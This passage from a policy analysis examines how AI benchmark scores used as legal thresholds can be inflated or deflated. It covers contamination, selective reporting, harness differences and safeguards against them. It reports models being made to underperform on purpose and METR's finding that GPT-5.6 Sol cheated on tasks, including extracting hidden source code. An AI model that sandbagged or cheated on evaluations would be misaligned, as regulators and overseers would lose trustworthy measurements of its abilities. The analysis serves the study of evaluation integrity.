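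In principle, a regulator could look for clusters of AI models just below its threshold, but there are very few models. Suppose that eight models score close to the threshold, and that without any gaming each is equally likely to fall on either side. Six or more would then land below it by chance about 14% of the time, and seven or more about 3.5% of the time. Nearly all eight would have to land below the threshold before the pattern was much evidence of gaming, and even then the regulator would not know which developers to suspect.

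### Would reputation deter low scores?

Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could deliberately get a low score. It could make the model itself do worse on the tests, or it could run the tests in a way that doesn't bring out what the model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to discourage both. Developers use these benchmarks to advertise their models, so a customer who sees a low score may conclude that the model is poor.

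Concern for reputation gives developers some reason not to lower their scores deliberately. A developer that fell from the top of a well-known benchmark to the middle would lose sales, and probably staff and investors too. But the legal duties begin at a single score, whereas the damage to reputation grows with the size of the fall. Suppose that each point lost on a 100-point composite costs a developer €2 million in sales, and that the legal duties would cost €10 million. A developer whose model would score eight points above the threshold if tested honestly would lose more than €16 million in sales by scoring below it, so it has no reason to try. One whose model would score three points above would lose a little over €6 million and avoid the €10 million cost. Reputation therefore deters large deceptions by the strongest developers, but does little to deter those whose models are within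 five points of the threshold.

A model just above the JRC threshold could fall below it with a very small drop in its score. If it were as far above the threshold as Mistral Large is below it, four more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond would be enough. That would lower its published result on the test by two percentage points, which few customers would notice.

The example so far assumes that customers and the regulator see the same score. If a developer can publish one result and submit another, submitting a low score doesn't reduce its sales, and the only deterrent is the risk of discovery. If discovery would cost €50 million in fines and lost trust, a developer that stands to save €10 million is deterred only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. The German banks were in a similar position, since borrowers never saw the risk estimates the banks sent to the supervisor.

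Dishonesty is harder to detect because a developer's published and submitted scores can differ for legitimate reasons. Hobbhahn and colleagues observe that most of the best published results on MMLU-Pro come from elaborate set-ups where the model sees 32 worked examples and gets eight attempts. Their own protocol allows no examples and one run. An honest developer would therefore often publish a higher score than it submitted. A regulator would need to know how large the gap usually is before calling one suspicious. A very low score can also be an accident, as it was for DeepSeek-R1.

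Besides relying on reputation, Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. They expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose developers who did. They would also specify the test procedure in detail. If the regulator got a substantially better result using the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's result would take precedence.

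That last rule works well against a developer that ran the test badly or misreported the result. It's much weaker if the model itself has been made to score below its ability, which is possible, because the regulator would follow the same procedure and get the same low score. The detailed procedure also helps less with long tasks that use tools, because the result depends on the software around the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues think it may be easier to make a model underperform on these tasks.

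Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority might use hidden questions, which developers can't prepare for. But customers can't see a poor result on a hidden test unless the authority publishes it. A poor result also stops hurting a developer's reputation when the benchmark gets old and developers no longer advertise their results on it. Replacing benchmarks regularly would help, provided customers follow the new ones.

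Once a model is on sale, outsiders can provide some of the missing oversight. Anyone with access can run the public benchmarks and compare the results with the scores the developer submitted, much as Thaddeus compared Columbia's two sets of figures. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison before release, when a regulator may most want to know what a model can do.

### Where the comparisons fail

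A regulator can repeat an AI test far more easily than it can re-examine a country's laws. Under the rough limits in the JRC proposal, running all six suggested benchmarks would take at most about $6,000 and 18 days of one person's time. WilmerHale's investigation of four countries' data took almost eight months, and its lawyers collected some five million documents. If somebody changed three of a model's results, as the Bank's staff changed three of China's data points, a second run would probably expose it. Repeating a test helps detect false reports and faulty runs, but not a model that has been made to score low.

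Unlike AI developers under the JRC proposal, Japanese carmakers also knew the cut-off in advance and could design for it. The proposed threshold rises with the leading models, so a developer that starts training today can't be sure what the threshold will be at release. A model just above the threshold might lose its designation at a later update. Its developer would then have less reason to deceive, because it could escape the duties within months by waiting. But changing a car takes years, whereas an AI developer can adjust a model or choose between versions in the last weeks before release, when it knows the threshold.

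These cases all became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often scores with consequences go wrong. Even the studies of German loans and Japanese cars, which cover whole markets, were possible partly because the rules created such a clear incentive to game them. Developers might game a composite AI score less if the duties it triggered cost little to meet, or more if designation shut a product out of a market.

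In the bank study, Behn and his colleagues could also compare the banks' estimates with what happened, because every loan is eventually repaid or not. A regulator of AI will mostly lack this kind of evidence, since there is no set date when a capability score is shown to be right or wrong. If a model scores low and nobody ever uses it for a cyberattack, the score may have been right, or the model may have had the ability without anyone trying to use it.

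## How AI benchmark scores rise without capability

When the same model gets two different scores, the difference isn't capability. Researchers can look for such differences, even without later events to compare the scores with, by rewording the questions, writing new ones, entering two copies of the model under different names, or changing the software that runs the test.

Benchmark scores can rise without a matching gain in capability for several reasons. Test questions end up in training data, developers train for the format of a test, companies choose which results to submit, testing software suits some models better than others, and some tasks are faulty. For a composite score, it matters whether a cause raises one component or several, because averaging does little to reduce errors that the components share.

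### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are posted. A benchmark is contaminated for any model that has trained on its questions. Contamination can happen by accident, and the developer may not know about it.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in deliberate contamination. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of every question from six benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. The published averages imply a rise on GPQA-diamond from about 42% to 59%, which is higher than the score of a third copy trained on 1.2 million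 ordinary examples. Five of the six scores rose, so a single training run can inflate most of the scores in a composite.

Rewording a benchmark's questions and checking whether the score falls misses much of the inflation caused by training on those questions. *CleanScore* (2026) contaminated four models and found that accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points on the wording the models had trained on, and by 19 points on paraphrases they had never seen. About three quarters of the gain remained after rewording, presumably because the models had learned the answers as well as the wording.

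The clearest evidence for leading models is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark has 500 software faults for a model to repair, and hidden tests check each repair. The JRC experts suggested a 50-problem subset for their basket. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 rounds, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original repair exactly from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution when given only the task's ID number.

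This proves exposure, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems the models remembered, so the effect on their scores is unknown. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar signs in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed a hidden answer option far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. However, the paper promotes its own method of generating questions, and the models may have guessed some options from a pattern in the others rather than from memory.

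### How faulty tasks reward memory

OpenAI also had at least six software engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Many of the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. Others checked for features that the description left out.

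Flaws like these lower the score of a model that does exactly what the description asks. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so such a model might stall at around 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. But a model that remembers the original repair knows the name of the function. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled release notes that named a parameter the hidden tests required. Further gains near the top of this benchmark may therefore come largely from memory.

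OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In an audit of those tasks, an automated filter flagged 286. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

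Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers' most common complaint, covering 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It could have passed them because the tests were lax, or because it remembered the solutions or guessed well.

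OpenAI has an interest in the results of these audits because it sells models that compete on both benchmarks. It also drew its first sample from problems that its model had failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. However, OpenAI reported in the first audit that its own model had seen some of the answers, and in the second it retracted its own advice. Outsiders can check much of this because the tasks are public.

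Both of these benchmarks take their tasks from the history of open-source projects and use tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. A faulty task distorts only the benchmark that contains it, but a composite that included both benchmarks would probably contain the same kinds of fault twice.

### Training for a format, and picking the best entry

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has no fixed set of questions to leak. Visitors type in any request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these comparisons, made between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers.

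Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data can raise a model's score on Arena-style requests. They trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of Arena-like requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training helped little on other tasks, so it would mostly inflate one component of a composite score. Companies don't have equal access to Arena data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received about 30%.

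The site also let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. To measure the benefit of testing several versions, they entered two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One copy got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069. The gap was luck, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

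The gain from entering more versions is harder to estimate. The paper also simulated this gain, but gives it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much Meta benefited. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard.

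Llama 4 also caused a dispute over which model a score belongs to. Meta's high-ranking entry on the Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena did not guarantee that a listed model matched the public one. A regulator would have the same problem if a provider tested one version and sold another.

Private testing matters less when the versions are alike, because near-copies make the same mistakes and offer few extra chances of a lucky score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that, under a range of plausible assumptions, choosing the best of 27 related versions calls for the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They also examine 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM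 Leaderboard. The third-ranked model's lead over the fourth is no longer good evidence that it is the better model if its developer tried three or more versions.

In 391 of the 394 cases, chance could explain a model's lead over the next one in the ranking, even without any private testing. Adjacent models in a list of nearly 400 are bound to have close scores, so this doesn't discredit the ranking as a whole, but it is a problem for a legal threshold, which has to separate two adjacent models.

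Yang and Chen also show that small tests contribute most of the chance variation in an average score. In one pair of tests, the smaller had 8.6% of the questions but produced about 91% of the chance variation. The JRC formula has the same weakness. We calculate that GPQA-diamond, with its 198 questions, accounts for about 80% of the chance variation in GPT-4o's composite score. A developer that submitted the luckiest of several versions would therefore benefit mostly from chance on that one test.

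### The same model under different conditions

The software around a model can change its score more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goal a model has to work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports tests of Astra in September 2026 with two sets of testing software, or harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

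| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The result depends heavily on how much the model reasons with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with OpenAI's features. The best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

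OpenAI had already argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% with the two settings on. OpenAI has reason to prefer the higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the claim that the settings matter.

Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7% are both valid, but they suit different purposes. OpenAI uses the features behind the higher score in its products, so that score may be a better guide to what customers can do with the model. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, as the fair way to compare companies. The mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses, as press reports did when they set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from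 a harness, not the model*, The Next Web gave 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for Astra and acknowledged that its own coverage had made the same comparison.

Hobbhahn and colleagues need only the differences between models, so they don't ask for the best possible software on long tasks. That works if plain software holds every model back equally. But a model that relies on keeping its earlier reasoning will lose more than one that doesn't, and the loss will recur on every test that uses the same software. Ordinary bugs can have similar effects. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center found and fixed several faults in the framework it used for its own run of the benchmark.

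Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, at a success rate of 50%. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
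|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both. The strict rule may be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It used other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this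 didn't change its conclusions.

### Does the order of models survive?

If every model's score rises by the same amount, their order stays the same, and so does the set of models that beat a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on this kind of stability, citing *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), which found that image-recognition methods ranked the same on a new dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs researchers had used to develop them. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real. It is weaker evidence about contamination, because the researchers trained the methods afresh on the new data, so nothing earlier models had memorised could affect the results.

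*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new photographs. On one of the new test sets, the 13 leading models' scores fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. The top seven lost an average of 0.6 points and the next six 0.8, though models so close to the maximum score had little room to differ. Losses exceeded ten points on a harder set, so the size of the drop partly reflects how difficult the new photographs were.

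The most direct recent evidence on language models is *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026), which ranked 47 public models by their answers to the original questions of four benchmarks, and again by their answers to reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect heavy contamination. A model known to have trained on the test questions fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when ranked on the reworded versions.

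Much of a contamination gain can survive rewording, so Xiao and Cheng's check with entirely new questions is more convincing than one with reworded questions. It gave a correlation of 0.972. They attribute the lower figure to the noise that a different set of questions adds. That is reasonable, but the result is only just above 0.97, the level below which they consider a ranking meaningfully changed.

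Their models are also older, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and all have downloadable parameters. None of the developers faced a legal threshold. The finding therefore makes it likely that ordinary, accidental contamination leaves rankings mostly intact. It is weaker evidence that rankings hold when companies have different access to practice data, or when a developer sets out to change its score. Xiao and Cheng note that a determined provider can evade every existing detection method.

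Even if inflation affects all models equally at any given time, it can grow, and a fixed score threshold would then gradually cover weaker models. Suppose a regulator sets its threshold at the score GPT-4o earned in 2025. Later models train on newer text, which may contain more copies of the test questions and more discussion of the answers. Retesting GPT-4o wouldn't correct for this, because GPT-4o never saw that text.

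### Ten points in the composite

In the JRC formula, ten unearned percentage points on GPQA-diamond add 0.33 to the composite score. By our arithmetic, that is enough to lift each of the three models just below GPT-4o over the threshold. Inflation spread over all four tests needs far fewer points on each:

| Model | Published score | Extra points needed on GPQA-diamond alone | Extra points needed on every test |
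|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.798 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Nova Pro | 0.739 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.523 | 14.4 | 4.6 |

A gain of about three points on every test raises the composite score as much as a gain of ten points on GPQA-diamond alone, and it is harder to spot because no single result stands out. The tiered version of the proposal would stop one of the three models, GPT-4o mini. It scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, below the 65% minimum, so it would fail whatever its GPQA-diamond score.

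Deliberate contamination could plausibly add ten points, since it raised a small Alibaba model's GPQA-diamond score by about 17 points in the experiment. Ten points is too high for the typical public model. When Xiao and Cheng compared each model's contamination on each benchmark with that of a clean reference, the median difference was zero and 95% of differences were at or below 3.5 points. But an extra 3.5 points on GPQA-diamond would still put Mistral Large over the threshold.

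These errors would impose duties on models that shouldn't have them. An inflated score for the reference model has the opposite effect. If GPT-4o's result on GPQA-diamond were ten points too high, the threshold would rise to 1.32, and Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 1.108, would be exempt.

Contamination can also change weights that a regulator derives from data, because it changes the correlations between tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated this by raising the scores of a random 30% of models on one test. The inflated test fell from 3rd place to a median of 14th in one collection when the method selected representative tests. A method that selects tests the others can't predict treated the contamination as new information and moved the test from 57th to 10th.

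Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that its index, the ECI, may overestimate some models as a result. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, the index inflates open models' scores more than closed models' and understates the real gap between them.

Epoch AI's own test runs and its use of independent leaderboards help against selective reporting. They do much less about contamination or training for a format, since a careful independent run of a contaminated model will give the same inflated score. Requiring at least four benchmark results limits how far one inflated score can move the index, but a model with only four results is far more exposed than one with twenty. Epoch AI keeps a model's best result on each benchmark, which helps the companies that work hardest to find the right settings.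 Under that rule, Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 would be 99.9%.

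## Safeguards and what each costs

To measure what a model can do, a regulator needs questions the developer hasn't seen, because rerunning a contaminated test doesn't help.

### Hidden questions

Hobbhahn and colleagues want every question in their basket to be public so that providers can test their own models. They also suggest that the authority keep hidden test sets, which providers can't use this way. A regulator can get some of the benefits of each approach by publishing one set and holding back another of the same kind. A model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it, and one that does much worse on the public set may be underperforming on purpose.

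This comparison requires many questions. If a model can answer 60% of such questions and each set has 200, the gap between its two scores has to exceed about 10 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions in each set, the threshold is about 4 points. Xiao and Cheng found that contamination in public models rarely added more than 3.5 points, so even with the larger sets the comparison would miss most ordinary cases, though it would catch a developer that had trained heavily on the test.

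The US government has started to build hidden tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. NIST's AI centre has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of about 30 models got roughly 67% right. Scale's head of policy said the company held the data back because models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale makes AI tests, so it has an interest in that argument. The 67% score doesn't show how much inflation the secrecy prevented, since measuring that would require comparison with a public version of the test.

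Hidden questions also become less secret with use, because they pass through the provider's servers when the provider hosts the model. If a regulator draws 200 questions at random from a pool of 1,000 every six months, it will have used about two thirds of the pool after five rounds. Replacing the used questions is expensive when experts have to write and check each one.

Keeping test questions hidden also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Outsiders could check much of OpenAI's evidence about broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because the tasks were public. A regulator could publish its questions after it stops using them, but by then it would already have used them to classify models. Hidden questions also don't help much if a developer has trained for the test's format, because those gains carry over to new questions in the same format.

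### Replacing tests that have become too easy

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones in updates every six months. Updating that often isn't excessive, given that leading scores on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months.

Faulty questions can make a benchmark's real ceiling lower than 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model that did exactly what each task asked might never score much above 84%. The proposal therefore lets the regulator lower the ceiling it uses to judge saturation. Otherwise, such a test could stay in the basket long after it had stopped separating the leading models. But this discretion means that the regulator's judgement about faulty questions can determine when a test leaves the basket, and therefore who is above the threshold.

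Updating the benchmarks or the reference model can change a model's legal status even if the model hasn't changed. If the authority dropped HumanEval from a plain average and kept GPT-4o as the reference, Mistral Large would come under the law. Changing the reference to o1-preview, an early version of o1 that the experts call a more realistic reference, would have a larger effect. The law would then cover two models in the JRC table instead of nine, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be among the seven that lost their designation.

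The experts intend this, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it no longer covers some models that are as dangerous as before. For example, a model that could help with a cyberattack before the threshold is updated can still do so afterwards. A moving threshold also makes planning harder for a developer whose model takes more than six months to build.

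### Linking old and new versions

A regulator can at least separate deliberate changes in the standard from accidental ones. It runs a group of models on both the old and the new version of the score, then finds the new score that is as far above the group's average as the old threshold was:

**New threshold = new mean + (new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × (old threshold − old mean)**

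For example, suppose ten models average 60 on the old version with a standard deviation of 10, and 45 on the new one with a standard deviation of 15. An old threshold of 70 was one standard deviation above average, so the equivalent new threshold is 60. If the authority then wants a stricter or looser standard, it can announce the change and give a reason.

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the group of models used. With ten models and a correlation of 0.9 between the two versions, the new threshold would have a standard error of about 3 points. If four successive updates each added an independent error of that size, the standard error would reach about 6 points after two years. A larger group would reduce the error, but the regulator would have to keep old models available and pay to test them again.

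Linking also assumes that both versions measure the same ability. If the new version adds tests of biology or long software projects, no formula can convert the old threshold to an equivalent one on the new scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks in a similar way and depends on a similar assumption.

### Ranges instead of single scores

Publishing an uncertainty range would show which verdicts depend on a few lucky answers. We calculate that, for models near the JRC threshold, the limited number of test questions alone creates a 95% range of about 0.26 on either side of the score. For four models besides GPT-4o, that range includes the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B scores just above it, while Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro score just below.

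The regulator then has to decide whether to cover models whose range includes the threshold. If it does, the law applies to twelve models instead of seven. Covering them misses fewer capable models but raises more false alarms. A regulator could instead test these five models further.

Most of the uncertainty comes from GPQA-diamond, and halving that test's contribution to it would take about 800 questions instead of 198. More questions wouldn't fix other kinds of error. For example, DeepSeek-R1's run was broken, so its uncertainty range would have described that run and been far from the threshold.

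### Testing the formula's own choices

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends testing how much a score depends on choices such as its components, weights and aggregation rule. The analyst varies these choices and records how the results change, and can then work out which choice affects the results most.

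A small version of this is possible with the JRC table. We used two rules, the arithmetic and the geometric mean, and applied each to all four tests and then with each test left out in turn. That makes ten versions of the score, all with GPT-4o as the reference. Only four models get different verdicts in different versions:

| Model | Verdict in the JRC example | Versions that cover it |
|---|---|---|
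| Gemini 1.5 Flash | covered | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | covered | 8 of 10 |
| Mistral Large | not covered | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | not covered | 2 of 10 |

The published formula doesn't cover Mistral Large, but most of these alternatives would. Its classification therefore depends on the formula, while the other 29 models are classified the same way whichever version is used. This doesn't mean Mistral Large is 70% likely to have high-impact capabilities, because the ten versions overlap and some are more reasonable than others.

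The calculation takes almost no work once the test results exist. But a developer that objects to its designation can later cite a published alternative that would have exempted it. A regulator might still prefer to find such cases before a court does. Like an uncertainty range, this analysis takes the test results as given, so it won't reveal errors in them.

### One threshold or separate limits

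A composite score can also hide one dangerous ability behind several mediocre ones. Replacing the limit on the composite with a separate limit on each test can address this weakness. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, uses separate limits.

Under the template, a developer fills in a maximum score for each of several benchmarks. Some, such as HumanEval, measure general ability, and others measure knowledge useful for biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. More thorough evaluations begin if a model reaches any of these limits or if the developer has trained it specially on chemical or biological data. METR sets the limits conservatively because it regards simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

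A simplified case shows how such a rule changes the errors. There are four tests, each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one unit. The weak model is truly one unit below the limit on every test, and the strong one is one unit above on every test. The specialist is four units above on one test and two below on the others. The composite is a plain average with the same limit. The second column gives the number of models each rule covers in the JRC table, with GPT-4o's results as the limits:

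| A model is covered if | JRC models covered | Weak model wrongly covered | Strong model missed | Specialist missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its composite reaches the limit | 9 | 2% | 2% | 84% |
| any one test reaches the limit | 16 | 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| all four tests reach the limit | 5 | 0.1% | 50% | almost always |

A composite score works best for models that are equally good at everything, because errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel in the average. It usually misses models that are strong in only one area. A rule that covers any model with one high score catches these models, but a single high score by chance is enough to trigger it.

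The JRC table has examples of such false alarms. Llama 3 8B, a small model, would be covered because it beats GPT-4o by 0.1 percentage points in mathematics. Llama 2 7B, whose mathematics result is either an error or an estimate, would also be covered. DeepSeek-R1 would not be covered under any of the three rules, because its broken run put it below GPT-4o on every test.

A regulator can reduce the false alarms by raising each limit. In the simplified case, limits about one and a half units higher would cut them to 2%, the same as for the composite. The rule would then miss the strong all-round model 24% of the time but the specialist less than 1% of the time. Whether separate limits or a composite works better depends on whether the regulator worries more about broad ability or one dangerous skill. A law could also use both, with a composite threshold for general duties and high separate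 limits for particular dangers.

### Safety tests as a second trigger

A model that can do something harmful won't necessarily do it when asked. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study in the JRC collection, therefore proposes a dual trigger. The regulator would consider capability alongside safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces dangerous output or behaves in harmful ways.

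Vanschoren recommends classifying models on a combination of the two triggers, but that leaves open whether one is enough. If each trigger misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, a law that requires only one trigger misses 4% of dangerous models and wrongly covers about 10% of harmless ones. A law that requires both misses 36% and wrongly covers about 0.25%. Requiring only one fits the study's argument better, since Vanschoren wants to catch dangerous models that are not among the most capable.

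The study's procedure only partly achieves this. Every model would first take cheap tests of general capability, along with checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with low capability and no warning signs would normally be exempt from further safety tests, unless its provider designed or deployed it for a sensitive field. An ordinary-looking chatbot with unusual knowledge of biology could therefore be exempted without taking a biology test.

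Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and warns that many cover very narrow topics and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyber risk are fairly well developed, but tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

A safety test such as DualChem can reveal behaviour that a test of chemical knowledge wouldn't. FedScoop reports that models answered most of the chemistry questions that they recognised might have a harmful use. But a developer can train a model to refuse the kinds of question a safety test contains, and users may be able to undo that training if the model is open. A good safety result therefore justifies an exemption less strongly than a bad result justifies closer scrutiny.

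### A cheap screen before an expensive examination

Examining every model closely would be expensive. In METR's template, the examination includes retraining the model for dangerous tasks and giving it the best available tools, as a malicious user with full access might. Developers would repeat it at least every six months. Both JRC studies propose starting with cheap steps so that most models would not need the expensive ones.

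For the 33 models in the table, the tiered version of the JRC formula reduces the number of test runs from 198 to 94 with the full basket of six benchmarks. All 33 are tested on MMLU-Pro, and the 14 that score at least 65% go on to the science and mathematics tests. Eleven of those meet the minimum marks and go on to the remaining tests. These 11 include all nine models above the composite threshold.

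In that version, the last step is still a composite score. In a fuller two-stage system, the score only selects models, and a proper examination decides. Here is a made-up case with 200 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The examination detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly condemns 5% of harmless ones. A strict screen passes on 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, and a lenient screen passes on 98% and 50%:

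| | Models examined | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models wrongly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 200 | 2 | 9 |
| Lenient screen | 110 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Strict screen | 54 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

A screen saves money and reduces false alarms, because the law covers a harmless model only if both stages wrongly flag it. It also increases misses, because a dangerous model escapes if either stage overlooks it. The screen should therefore send models on to the second stage readily, since a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary examination, while a missed model is not examined further. By that standard, the JRC's cut-off of 65% on MMLU-Pro is risky, because it screened out DeepSeek-R1 on the basis of one faulty run. A rule requiring a second run after a suspiciously low result would be a cheap fix.

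Screening also reduces the incentive to manipulate scores if the examination puts little burden on developers. If the examination delays a release by months, developers have nearly as much reason to manipulate the screen as they would a final verdict.

### Secret weights

Hiding questions stops developers from memorising answers, while hiding the weights in a composite score is meant to stop them from concentrating on whatever the formula rewards most. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed hidden weights in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), using a model in which a worker has two tasks and knows which one he finds easier.

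Suppose a developer has ten units of effort, each of which adds 1 point on test A or 0.9 points on test B. If it knows that each test counts for half of the composite score, it does best by putting everything into A, which raises the composite by 5 points, compared with 4.75 for an even split. Suppose the regulator instead announces that it will count only one test, chosen by a coin toss after the work is done. Putting everything into A then gains either 10 points or nothing, while an even split gains 5 or 4.5. A cautious developer will therefore split its effort, though one that cares only about the average gain will still choose A.

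This kind of secrecy therefore depends on risk aversion. Ederer and his colleagues find that it is more likely to beat a published scheme when the employer badly needs both tasks done, the worker has only a weak preference between them, and the worker dislikes risk. It also does better when errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely related. However, the worker bears more risk for the same total effort. A large AI company might not mind the risk of a modest compliance cost, in which case secret weights would change little.

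Uncertainty about weights could also make it harder to stay below a threshold. For Alibaba to avoid designation of Qwen2.5-72B under a plain average, the model would have to lose just over 3.7 percentage points in mathematics. If Alibaba knew only that mathematics would count for between 25% and 40%, with the other tests sharing the rest equally, the model would have to lose more than 8.2 points to be sure of staying below the threshold. Customers are more likely to notice a drop of that size.

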